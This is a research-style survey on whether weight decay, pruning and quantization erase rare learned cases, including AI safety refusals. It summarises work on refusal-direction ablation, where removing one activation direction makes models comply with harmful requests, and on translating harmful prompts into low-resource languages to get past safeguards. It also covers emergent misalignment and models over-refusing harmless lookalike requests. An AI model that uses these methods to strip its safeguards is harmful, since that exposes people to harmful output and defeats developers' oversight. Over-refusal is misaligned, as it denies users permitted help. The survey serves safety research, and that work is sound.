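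Because the rule in this task has a known form, Doshi and colleagues could find the neurons that carried it. A neuron that serves the rule has weights that rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves of different frequencies, and for such a neuron almost everything lands on one frequency. They scored this with the inverse participation ratio, a measure from physics:

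$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^2\right)^2}$$

where $\tilde u_j$ is the strength of frequency $j$. The score is 1 when a single frequency has all the strength and 1/97 when all 97 share it equally. Without decay, the neurons fell into two separate groups, one with high scores and one with low. Deleting neurons one at a time from the low end reduced accuracy on the wrong sums while accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Deleting from the high end did the reverse. The network had kept its exceptions and its rule in different places, and at a decay of 15 almost all the low-scoring neurons had turned into high-scoring ones.

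As step 2 predicts, the exceptions go first, and the rule survives until the pressure is much higher. But the pressure was enormous. At a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 15 removes 15 percent of every weight at each step, about 15,000 times as much as a coefficient of 0.1 removes at a learning rate of 0.0001. A one-layer transformer and a three-layer network also shifted from memorizing to following the rule as decay rose. The collapse at a decay of 20 is more specific to the setup. The network reached perfect accuracy on new sums, then fell back to guessing as its weights shrank toward zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this only with adaptive training methods such as AdamW and with activation functions like the square, for which the gradient shrinks faster than the weights do. Other networks may lose their rules more gradually.

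Wrong answers are only a partial stand-in for real exceptions. The two look the same during training, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a penalty removes items that must be memorized. But the wrong answers were never correct on new sums, so forgetting them all did not lower test accuracy. Forgetting "oxen" would hurt a language model, because the word can appear in new text about farming. Real exceptions also come in families, like "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", and a family takes less capacity to store than the same number of random answers. The wrong answers were not rare either, since they made up a third of the training data and the network saw each of them at every step. The study therefore varied the strength of the pressure but not how often an exception occurred, so it can't locate a frequency threshold.

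### Classes that lose while the average gains

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, asked whether a penalty that improves average accuracy improves every class. They trained standard image networks on ImageNet at many strengths of weight decay, averaging 20 runs for each. As decay rose, some classes became more accurate and others less. At 95 percent confidence, they could reject the hypothesis that decay had raised a class's accuracy for 30 percent of the 1,000 classes in a ResNet50 and 17 percent in a DenseNet121. If decay had no effect, they would reject it for about 5 percent by chance. In ConvNeXt-tiny, a more recent design, they could reject it for 79 percent of classes, so the setting seems to have suited that network poorly overall, rather than helping most classes and hurting a few.

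The largest drops in the study came from altering the training pictures, not from weight decay. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 68 to 46 percent when training used random cropping, which keeps only part of each picture. For some classes, a small piece of the picture no longer shows what the object is. *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) examined these drops of up to 20 percent, and it also studied altered pictures.

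Pinto and colleagues cite the ImageNet result as evidence that stronger decay makes a model favour common classes over rare ones. But ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, so the classes that lost accuracy were not rare. The better reading is that a single penalty for the whole network suits some classes and not others, for reasons such as how varied their pictures are, and that average accuracy hides this whether or not the classes that do worse are rare. So a drop in accuracy on a rare category, in a model trained with strong decay, does not by itself prove that rarity was the cause.

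When Balestriero and colleagues applied random cropping only to the classes that benefited from it, the other classes still got worse at about the same pace as before, because all the classes share the network. They point out that weight decay can't be confined to some classes either, because applying it only on steps that show those classes is roughly equivalent to applying a weaker decay to all classes.

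### Rare classes that gained

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (Alshammari, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They found that when a network is trained on a long-tailed set of pictures, its last-layer weights grow much larger for common classes than for rare ones, which makes it guess common classes too often. Weight decay shrinks large weights the most, so it should even them out. Earlier work on long-tailed pictures had mostly used a small default decay, 0.0002 in the code they checked, which scored no better than no decay.

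The main test used a cut-down CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had about 500 pictures and the smallest had 5. The researchers tuned the weight decay on a test set with equal numbers of pictures in every class. In a second stage of training, they retrained only the last layer, sometimes with a class-balanced loss, which makes mistakes on rare classes count for more.

| Training | Over 100 pictures | 20 to 100 | Under 20 | All classes |
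|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 64.1% | 35.8% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Tuned decay | 76.9% | 44.3% | 12.2% | 46.1% |
| Tuned decay, then balanced loss alone | 77.0% | 45.9% | 13.6% | 47.1% |
| Tuned decay, then decay alone | 77.0% | 45.9% | 14.0% | 47.2% |
| Tuned decay, then both | 72.8% | 49.7% | 31.8% | 52.4% |

Decay alone raised average accuracy by nearly 8 points, but classes with under 20 pictures gained less than 1 point. Only the combination in the last row improved those classes substantially, to almost three times their original accuracy, while the most common classes lost about 4 points. In the second stage, neither the balanced loss nor decay helped much without the other. This fits the break-even calculation, since counting errors on rare classes more heavily has the same effect as making those classes more frequent.

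On iNaturalist, a natural collection of 8,142 species, weight decay alone raised accuracy on species with fewer than 20 pictures from 43.9 to 61.5 percent, nearly as large a gain as the common species had. On a long-tailed ImageNet, decay alone again did little for the rarest classes, raising accuracy from 12.5 to 14.2 percent, but a second stage with decay and the balanced loss brought it to 41.0. For CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, though not for ImageNet, Alshammari and colleagues tuned decay on the same pictures they used to measure accuracy, which somewhat inflates the figures for those two datasets.

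Tuned weight decay did not lower accuracy on rare classes in any of the three datasets. That rules out a simple version of step 2 in which any added decay lowers accuracy on rare classes to raise it on the others. But the decay strength was chosen using a measure that weighted rare and common classes equally, so a setting strong enough to erase the rare classes would have scored badly and been rejected. Accuracy fell again when decay was too high, and the best strength was lower for larger datasets.

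### The usual strength, and what it does

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight decay of 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Among runs whose settings are public, GPT-3, LLaMA and OLMo all used it. In the paper's own runs, values below 0.1 made little difference to the loss.

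D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay plays a different role in modern networks from the regularizing one in classical theory. A pretraining run often goes through its text only once, so the model has little chance to overfit, and decay mainly makes training steadier. Pinto and colleagues cite findings that AdamW with decay reaches a lower training loss than Adam without it, especially toward the end of a run. A complexity penalty could only raise the best achievable training loss, so where decay lowers the loss, it must be helping optimization more than it restricts the model.

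Normalization, a step in most modern networks that rescales a layer's output, is part of the explanation. When it follows a set of weights, halving all of those weights doesn't change what the network computes, but an update of the same size is then twice as large relative to the weights and changes their direction more. For such weights, decay acts like a higher learning rate and does not penalize what they store.

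AdamW's rule also shows how long a weight keeps what it has learned. Han and colleagues mention work by Wang and Aitchison that treats the weights as a moving average of past updates. If $u_t$ is Adam's update at step $t$ and the learning rate $\eta$ stays fixed, applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$\theta_T=(1-\eta\lambda)^T\theta_0-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^{T-1-t}u_t$$

Each update loses a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its influence at every later step. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0001 and weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, an update takes about 69,000 steps to lose half its influence. With $\lambda$ at 1, it takes about 6,900. Common cases are hardly affected because training constantly renews their updates. A case that appeared only once, at the start of a 100,000-step run, would keep about 37 percent of its influence under the first setting and almost none under the second, unless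 other data reinforced it. This calculation ignores how later updates respond to the decay, and it describes weights, so it doesn't directly predict behaviour.

In *AlphaDecay*, He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) pretrained smaller models, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text without repeating any of it. The best of three light decay settings lowered perplexity on held-out text from 33.2 to 32.4 in the smallest model and from 16.1 to 14.7 in the largest, compared with no decay. Their coefficients, 0.00001 and below with Adam, can't be compared directly with AdamW's 0.1. Perplexity is an average over running text, so the gain could hide the kind of losses on rare words that Pinto and colleagues measured.

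### Heavier decay in pretraining

Han and colleagues tested whether the default weight decay is too low. They pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 families, at decay strengths up to 10. They then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on twelve tasks: six in reasoning, five in language and common sense, and one in safety.

At a standard ratio of 20 tokens of text per parameter, the lowest pretraining loss on held-out text came at a decay of 0.5 to 1, depending on the model, and the best performance on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning came at 1. With seven times as much text per parameter, the default of 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss than 0.3 or 1, but the model pretrained at 0.3, whose loss was slightly higher, did best after fine-tuning. A decay of 10 could badly damage pretraining. Han and colleagues also found that decay reduced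 overfitting on the training data, and they cite earlier work in which stronger decay made models forget benchmark questions that had leaked into their training text.

Fine-tuning on safety data worked better on models pretrained with weight decay above the default, which is evidence against the idea that strong simplicity pressure makes safe behaviour harder to teach. But the experiment didn't test stronger decay during or after safety training. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were overall, and this average can improve while answers to some unusual kind of request get worse, just as the average loss on film reviews barely reflected the trouble with rare words.

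Strong weight decay is easiest to justify when a developer has ample computing power but limited text, and so must train on the same text repeatedly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for eight passes with a 300-million-parameter model trained for sixteen.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that, without tuning the weight decay, one could wrongly conclude that the larger model is worse. Higher decay also made it worthwhile to use a higher learning rate and more passes over the data. The training and held-out losses at first fell much more slowly than with the usual decay of 0.1, but they ended lower. A possible reason is that the weights act as a moving average of past updates, so when the learning rate drops late in training, each update's influence lasts longer and the weights settle.

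Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the extra loss from repeating data with a single overfitting coefficient, and found that a weight decay of 1 cut that coefficient by about 70 percent. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trains a model with one shared table of token vectors for reading and predicting, and applies weight decay to that table. Together with reshuffling how the text is packed into sequences on each pass, this lowered the held-out loss. Each rare word has its own row in the table, so minority collapse would show up there if it happened. The reported gain is in the overall loss, on a heavily filtered collection of text that probably contains less of the unusual material in the tail.

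A model trained for sixteen passes over its data sees even a one-off sentence sixteen times. Strong decay then has less time to weaken what the model learned from the sentence before it appears again, whereas in a single pass it never reappears. Results from repeated data are therefore weak evidence of what a decay of 1 would do to one-off cases in an ordinary run.

### When shrinking helps a rare case

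A textbook calculation accounts for most of the disagreement. Let $d$ be how far the right answer for a rare case lies from what the rest of the model would predict, and suppose the model estimates that distance from $n$ noisy examples, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. A penalty makes it keep only a share $s$ of its estimate. The expected squared error on new examples is then

$$(1-s)^2d^2+s^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

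The first term is the error from ignoring part of a real difference, and the second is the error from fitting noise. With a squared penalty, $s=n/(n+c)$, where $c$ grows with the strength of the penalty, so estimates for rare cases shrink the most. The table uses $\sigma^2=1$ and $c=4$.

| Case | Examples | Distance from the rule | Error, no penalty | Error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, close to the rule | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
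| Rare, far from the rule | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.31 |
| Common, far from the rule | 400 | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |

The same penalty halves the error on one rare case and makes the error on another about nine times as large, although each has four examples. It barely affects the common exception. Shrinking the weights can only worsen the fit on the training examples, which is why the penalty did harm on the film reviews but often helped in tests on new pictures.

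A rare bird in iNaturalist belongs in the first row. It has feathers and a beak like thousands of others, so a network trained on a few pictures of it is more likely to learn an accidental detail of the background than to miss something essential. The planted wrong sums are an extreme version, in which the true distance is zero and everything the network stored was noise. The rare characters in Zhou and colleagues' experiment belong in the second row, because their values were exact and unrelated to anything else. In that experiment, a decay of 0.5 increased the error on new inputs several-fold. A developer who tunes decay on average performance will settle on a strength that suits whichever kind is more common in the test, and can lose accuracy on the other kind without noticing.

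How far an unusual harmful request is from the rule depends on how much the right response differs from what the model would do with the most similar ordinary request. A disguised request that still looks dangerous is close to the rule, while one that looks like a harmless chemistry question but needs the opposite response is far from it.

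## Is safe handling of unusual requests a rule or a set of exceptions?

Step 3 of the argument is that models store the safe handling of unusual requests as rare cases. The clearest sign that a model had learned a rule instead would be that it responds correctly to kinds of request missing from its training.

### Four kinds of safe behaviour

Safe handling of unusual requests may be a rule for some kinds of behaviour and a set of exceptions for others. The simplest kind is refusing a plainly harmful request, such as a request for a threatening letter to a neighbour. Safety training contains many similar requests with the same evident purpose and right response. Leaving out any one of them should not change the model's behaviour, so the model has almost certainly learned a common rule that covers them.

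A harmful request can also come in an unfamiliar form, language or field. The person might ask for the same letter in Twi, a language of Ghana, or for a birthday poem that only the neighbour would recognize as a threat. The model should still refuse, but a rule covers the request only if the model represents it much like the plain version.

A photographer who asks how to shoot a bride in bad light is making a harmless request that looks harmful. This request is an exception if the model's rule depends on alarming words, but the model has no exception to store if its rule depends on what someone could do with the answer.

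Some policies apply only in narrow circumstances. A homework service for children might let its model explain how grape juice ferments but never recommend a wine, although the same model recommends wine elsewhere. The model can't derive this policy from a general idea of harm. If the service puts the policy in the prompt, the model needs only the common skill of following instructions, and a penalty on weights can't remove the prompt. But if the policy comes from training alone, the model has to store the condition in its weights.

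### A shared mechanism for refusing

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in open language models to a single direction in the models' activations, the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer as it processes an input. Their method, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, later applied to 14 languages, compares average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

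$$r=\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{harmful}]-\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{harmless}],\qquad x'=x-(x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

Here $x$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position in the text, and $\hat r$ is the direction $r$ scaled to length one. The second equation removes the activation's component along $\hat r$. Models then comply with many harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding the direction instead makes them refuse harmless requests.

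This is good evidence that a model has one main way of refusing, but weaker evidence that it has one way of recognizing harm, because hundreds of separately stored cases could all trigger the same refusal.

Refusals are also less uniform than a single direction suggests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer, and of harmless requests that only look harmful. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

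Pushing the activations along any of the eleven directions had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into individual features, only a few of them active at once. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialized ones that mostly affected the wording. If a penalty removed that tail, the model might refuse just as often but in blander terms. The shared core can't solve the photographer's problem, because making refusal stronger or weaker helps only if some other part of the model can already tell the photographer's request about the bride from a threat.

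Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that contribute to many kinds of harmful answers. They estimated how much deleting each weight would disrupt harmful answers, excluded weights important for ordinary tasks, and deleted the highest-scoring of the rest. Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled refusal. Deleting weights chosen using only requests about malicious software also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The same procedure could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

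So the machinery that produces harmful answers is compact and general, unlike a collection of facts. But it doesn't recognize harmful requests, and the edited models could still do that and explain the risks. They also became more cautious, refusing some harmless questions about money. The study therefore supports the view that one part of safety behaviour works as a rule, but step 3 depends mostly on recognizing harmful requests.

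Another way to look for a common rule is to check whether models that refuse one kind of harm also refuse the others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models for *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain many correlated results. The leading factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next on one set of prompts and 3.3 times as strong on a second, barely above the researchers' minimum of 3 for treating safety as a single quantity.

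They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, but the factor describes differences between models. A developer that does more safety training probably does more for every kind of harm, which would produce a single strong factor even if each model handled each kind separately.

### The same harm in another language

Translation is a cleaner test because it makes a request less familiar without changing the harm or the right response. The early results were poor. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful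 content as prompts in well-resourced languages, even when users weren't trying to evade the safeguards.

Wang and colleagues gave three open models 572 harmful prompts in each language and measured how often the models complied. The table shows results for five of the languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
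| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

A classifier labelled the replies as refusals or compliance after they were translated back into English, so it may have counted some muddled Yoruba replies as compliance. But the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain it.

Removing the refusal direction computed from English sharply raised compliance in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 57 to 87 percent, so the shared mechanism had been producing some refusals there. Many harmful requests in languages other than English failed to trigger this mechanism because the models' activations separated them poorly from harmless ones.

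Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured that separation for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. If $r_{en}$ is the English refusal direction and $r_\ell$ is the difference between average harmful and harmless activations in another language, the retained share of the English signal is

$$\frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}$$

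In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was below 10 percent for eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language, and 27 percent for the other, Swahili in Llama. It was negative for six combinations, meaning that harmful prompts moved the activations slightly the wrong way. Prompts that native speakers had rewritten to suit the local culture gave nearly the same directions as literal translations, so cultural wording wasn't the main problem. The study examined only activations, so it doesn't show how often the models complied.

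Both studies are consistent with a general safety rule that some requests fail to trigger. A model with such a rule doesn't need to store an exception for threats in Yoruba, but it does need to process Yoruba well enough to recognize a threat. Simplicity pressure could then harm safety indirectly, by removing what the model has learned about a rare language. But recognizing the meaning may not always be enough. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which models did worse on Indian languages in Roman script than in native script, even when they seemed to infer the user's meaning correctly.

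### Newer models and the shrinking gap

The gap between languages is much smaller in recent large models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of prompts in ten languages ranging from English to Javanese, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the difference between the best- and worst-resourced languages was within 1 percent. Smaller models still give unsafe replies in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but 35 unsafe replies out of 375 to the same prompts in five other languages. The estimate of the remaining gap is rough, because zero in 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent and a small classifier labelled the replies.

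In some models the pattern is reversed. Of the 61 configurations that Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested, 22 gave unsafe responses most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations. Grok models answered unsafely 22 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Bengali. Failure to understand the foreign prompts accounted for only about 2 percent of responses. If these models had stored the safe response to each request mainly in English, they should not have done better in Bengali. The results fit better with a rule shared across languages that something in English training weakens.

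To separate a general weakness in a language from trouble with particular requests, Zhang, Patel and colleagues borrowed a model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Model $j$ has general safety $\theta_j$, with an adjustment $\delta_{jL}$ for language $L$. Prompt $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$ in English, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. The term $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty of language $L$ as a whole, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of prompt $i$ in that language.

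A large $\tau$ marks a case that the general pattern doesn't cover, as we would expect from step 3. The largest values clustered in physical harms such as theft and weapons, and in languages with less training data. Translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. The fitting method pushes most $\tau$ values towards zero by design, so the many small values aren't evidence for a rule. The large values are better evidence that exceptions exist.

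The gap may have closed because larger models process rare languages well enough for their general rule to apply, or because developers added safety examples in those languages. MultiJail's prompts date from 2024 and its languages are an obvious choice for such training, so languages outside the set are a better test. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 South Asian languages and found that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models refused harmless prompts in less common scripts, and others missed real harm. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, the measure is strict, because verdicts that were each correct 90 percent of the time, independently, would all be correct on only 28 percent of prompts. The result is still evidence against a rule that works equally well in every language.

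### What an exception adds to the weights

A small linear model illustrates how harmless lookalikes differ from plain refusals. Suppose a request can have three features: the word "shoot", a context involving a stranger, and one involving a camera. The model adds the weights of the features present and refuses if the total is above zero.

Training first sets a target score of +1 for a harmful request that contains "shoot" and mentions a stranger. The weights that reach this target with the smallest sum of squares are 1/2 on each feature, which gives a sum of 0.5. The photographer's request, which contains "shoot" and mentions a camera, then scores +1/2, so the model refuses it. If training also sets a target of −1 for the photographer's request, the smallest solution has weights of 0 on "shoot", 1 on the stranger and −1 on the camera. Its sum of squares is 2, four times as large.

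If photographers' requests were rare in training and nothing else taught the model to give weight to the camera, a strong penalty would shrink that weight and the model would start refusing photographers again. Losing exceptions therefore makes a model refuse harmless lookalikes and help with unfamiliar harmful requests. But many ordinary questions about photography also teach the model that a camera makes "shoot" harmless. The lookalikes most at risk are those whose harmless context is itself rare. This fits research that Badhe and colleagues cite, in which heavy instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) made models extend safety refusals to obscure but harmless questions.

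### Why the general solution can have smaller weights

The same arithmetic explains why a narrow behaviour can be harder to learn than a broad one. Suppose every example in a small training set has nine features in common with requests of all kinds and one feature that marks its own subject, and the model must give each example a total score of 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so it is 1 if the model uses only the subject's feature, with a weight of 1, and 1/9 if it uses only the nine common features, with a weight of 1/9 each. The general solution has the smaller penalty because it spreads the score over more features.

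The smallest solution gives each of the ten features a weight of 1/10, so requests on other subjects score 0.9. Keeping the behaviour narrow requires either the large weight on the subject's feature or training examples that show where the behaviour should stop.

Emergent misalignment is an example of training that spreads too far. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a model reaches general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment, judged by the efficiency and stability of the solutions. They tried to find a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under different learning-rate schedules, but no schedule produced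 a clearly narrower effect at a similar training loss. They tested only one dataset and one model, and a different kind of training might still find a narrow solution.

Generalization from harmful fine-tuning has limits, though. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 ordinary prompts were from the harmful fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, reduced the effect by about half on average. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.6) with human scores.

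These experiments trained harmful behaviour, but safe behaviour may spread in a similar way. If so, safety training would cover unusual requests that the model represents much like its training examples and miss those it represents differently. In the ten-feature example, a request with only three of the common features would score 0.3 instead of 0.9. More varied safety examples would extend the coverage, even without an example of every kind of request.

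The children's homework service has the opposite problem. The simplest solutions are to recommend wine everywhere or nowhere, and making the recommendation conditional takes extra weights. A strong penalty might therefore keep the more common behaviour and drop the condition. The loss could also be gradual. In a simplified calculation by Varma and colleagues, a less efficient circuit may disappear or only weaken, depending on how fast the network's output grows with its weights.

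### A rule can also be lost

A model can lose even a general rule, and this can happen without weight decay. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) followed a small grammatical rule through the ordinary pretraining of an 11.5-million-parameter language model on web text. Under this rule, the model should prefer "she" to "he" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because". By step 925 it chose correctly on 94 percent of test sentences it had not seen. By step 3,500 its score was close to zero, although the training data still contained evidence for the rule. It continued to answer correctly when the sentence began with "Tom".

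The model still had the sentence pattern, but a more common pattern, the general preference for "he", had displaced the rule. Li and Sreedhar tracked the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he". In the two runs where the measurement was reliable, it fell below zero at nearly the same step as the rule collapsed. The rule survived in all nine runs on a collection of simple children's stories, which had much more evidence for it. It survived in none of the runs on web text, though one run came close. Reducing the training text changed how much the rule weakened but never whether it survived.

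Because the two collections differ in many ways, Li and Sreedhar also altered one of them, the children's stories. They changed some instances of "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel, then tested whether the model still chose "an" before such words.

| Share of "an" changed | Correct examples per wrong one | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
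| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The decline is smooth, and this experiment adds evidence against the rule rather than only making the rule rare. The safety counterpart would be a disguised harmful request that closely resembles many ordinary requests the model should answer. Each of those ordinary examples would support the competing habit of answering. The researchers' predictions of where the survival boundary would fall were wrong, so the study gives no frequency threshold to apply elsewhere.

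Weight decay didn't cause the collapse. The web runs used none, while the runs on children's stories, which kept the rule, used 0.2, reduced to zero over training. A model trained on the stories with the web runs' optimizer settings still ended at 93 percent. This competition exists without strong simplicity pressure, though such pressure could add to it.

Restoring the rule was harder than destroying it. Li and Sreedhar added sentences with other girls' names to the web text, at up to three times the density that had sustained the rule in the stories, and the rule didn't recover. Adding all the extra sentences early, before the rule usually collapsed, didn't work either. In one of those runs the score reached 100 percent, then fell again once the extra sentences stopped.

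In Pythia, a family of public models trained by another group, the smallest models also learned the rule and then lost it, but this no longer happened at 410 million parameters. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models retain rarer tasks. Today's large models are therefore unlikely to lose this pronoun rule, although a much rarer rule with a strong competitor might still be at risk. Li and Sreedhar tried their interventions only on the small model, so it is unknown whether lost rules are as hard to restore in a large one.

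### Frequency in training and frequency in use

A wrong response matters more when people make the request often, but whether the model learns and keeps the right response depends on how often training supports it. These frequencies can differ greatly because developers choose the training mix. Suppose one request in a million asks for a threat disguised as a poem. If 500 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples are requests like this, they are 5,000 times as common in that phase of training as in use. A request that is rare in use then wouldn't be a rare case for the simplicity penalty. Repeating examples has a similar effect.

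Conversely, a new disguise may become popular among users when no safety example resembles it, and then only a general rule can cover it. The phase of training also matters. A rule that a developer supports heavily for a while can fade when later data support a competing habit, as in the run where the pronoun rule failed once the extra sentences stopped.

Counting only the safety examples in an unfamiliar language would underestimate how much training data supports refusing harmful requests in that language. Ordinary Yoruba text contains few refusals, but it teaches the model what Yoruba requests mean, and that may be what lets the model apply its existing refusal rule. A fair measure of how rare such a request is would include this text and every refusal, in any language, that trains the shared mechanism.

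## What pruning and quantization remove, refusals included

None of the weight decay experiments described so far tested how a model refuses unusual requests. The nearest evidence comes from compression, which developers use to make a trained model smaller or faster. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Both shorten the description of the model, so the cases it first stops handling correctly might also be the ones it would lose under a simplicity penalty.

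Compression is still an indirect test of simplicity pressure, which shapes a model while it learns. If a penalty shrinks a weight that refusals need, further training can restore the weight or produce a way to refuse that incurs less penalty. Compressing a finished model usually allows no such correction, so it can do damage that a penalty during training would not. It also can't show which cases a penalty would have kept the model from learning, because the original model has already learned them.

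Quantization resembles a simplicity penalty less than pruning does. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of 16 values, so it changes all the weights a little instead of targeting particular ones. Four bits per weight is slightly more than the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found small models could store, so a 4-bit copy may have room for everything the original learned.

### Images that pruned networks get wrong

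In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 image networks at each of several pruning levels. They removed the smallest weights in stages during training, so the remaining weights could adapt. This makes their study closer to simplicity pressure than most later studies are.

They counted a test image as affected by pruning if the 30 pruned networks' most common label for it differed from the 30 unpruned networks' most common label, regardless of which was correct. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average. The table gives the results for ImageNet.

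| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with an uneven change | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy by less than a point. Removing 90 percent lowered it by 4 points but changed the usual predicted label on 10 percent of the test images. The losses were concentrated in the classes that did worse than average, which lost more than the others gained.

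The smaller counts are probably mostly noise, since the significance test should pick out about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance. Storing the weights with 16 bits each, which hardly changes a network, gave counts of 58 classes and 2,019 images.

The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got about 40 percent of them right, compared with 77 percent of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were affected. Of the affected images, 44 percent required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59 against 40 percent) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20 against 9 percent). Feldman and Zhang found that networks had memorized a similar mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled images.

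Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression hurts the long tail, but ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size, and people's descriptions of an image measure how difficult it is, not how rare. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) came closer to measuring rarity. It found that pruning disproportionately harms performance on under-represented features, and that compression amplified existing bias on the examples it affected most.

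Quantization did less damage than pruning in the 2019 experiments. Storing weights with 8 bits each affected between 119 and 144 classes, depending on the method, while removing 70 percent of the weights affected 372. The compressed networks are similar in size, with quantization leaving about a quarter of the original bits and pruning about 30 percent, not counting the space needed to record which weights remain.

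### Answers that flip while the average holds

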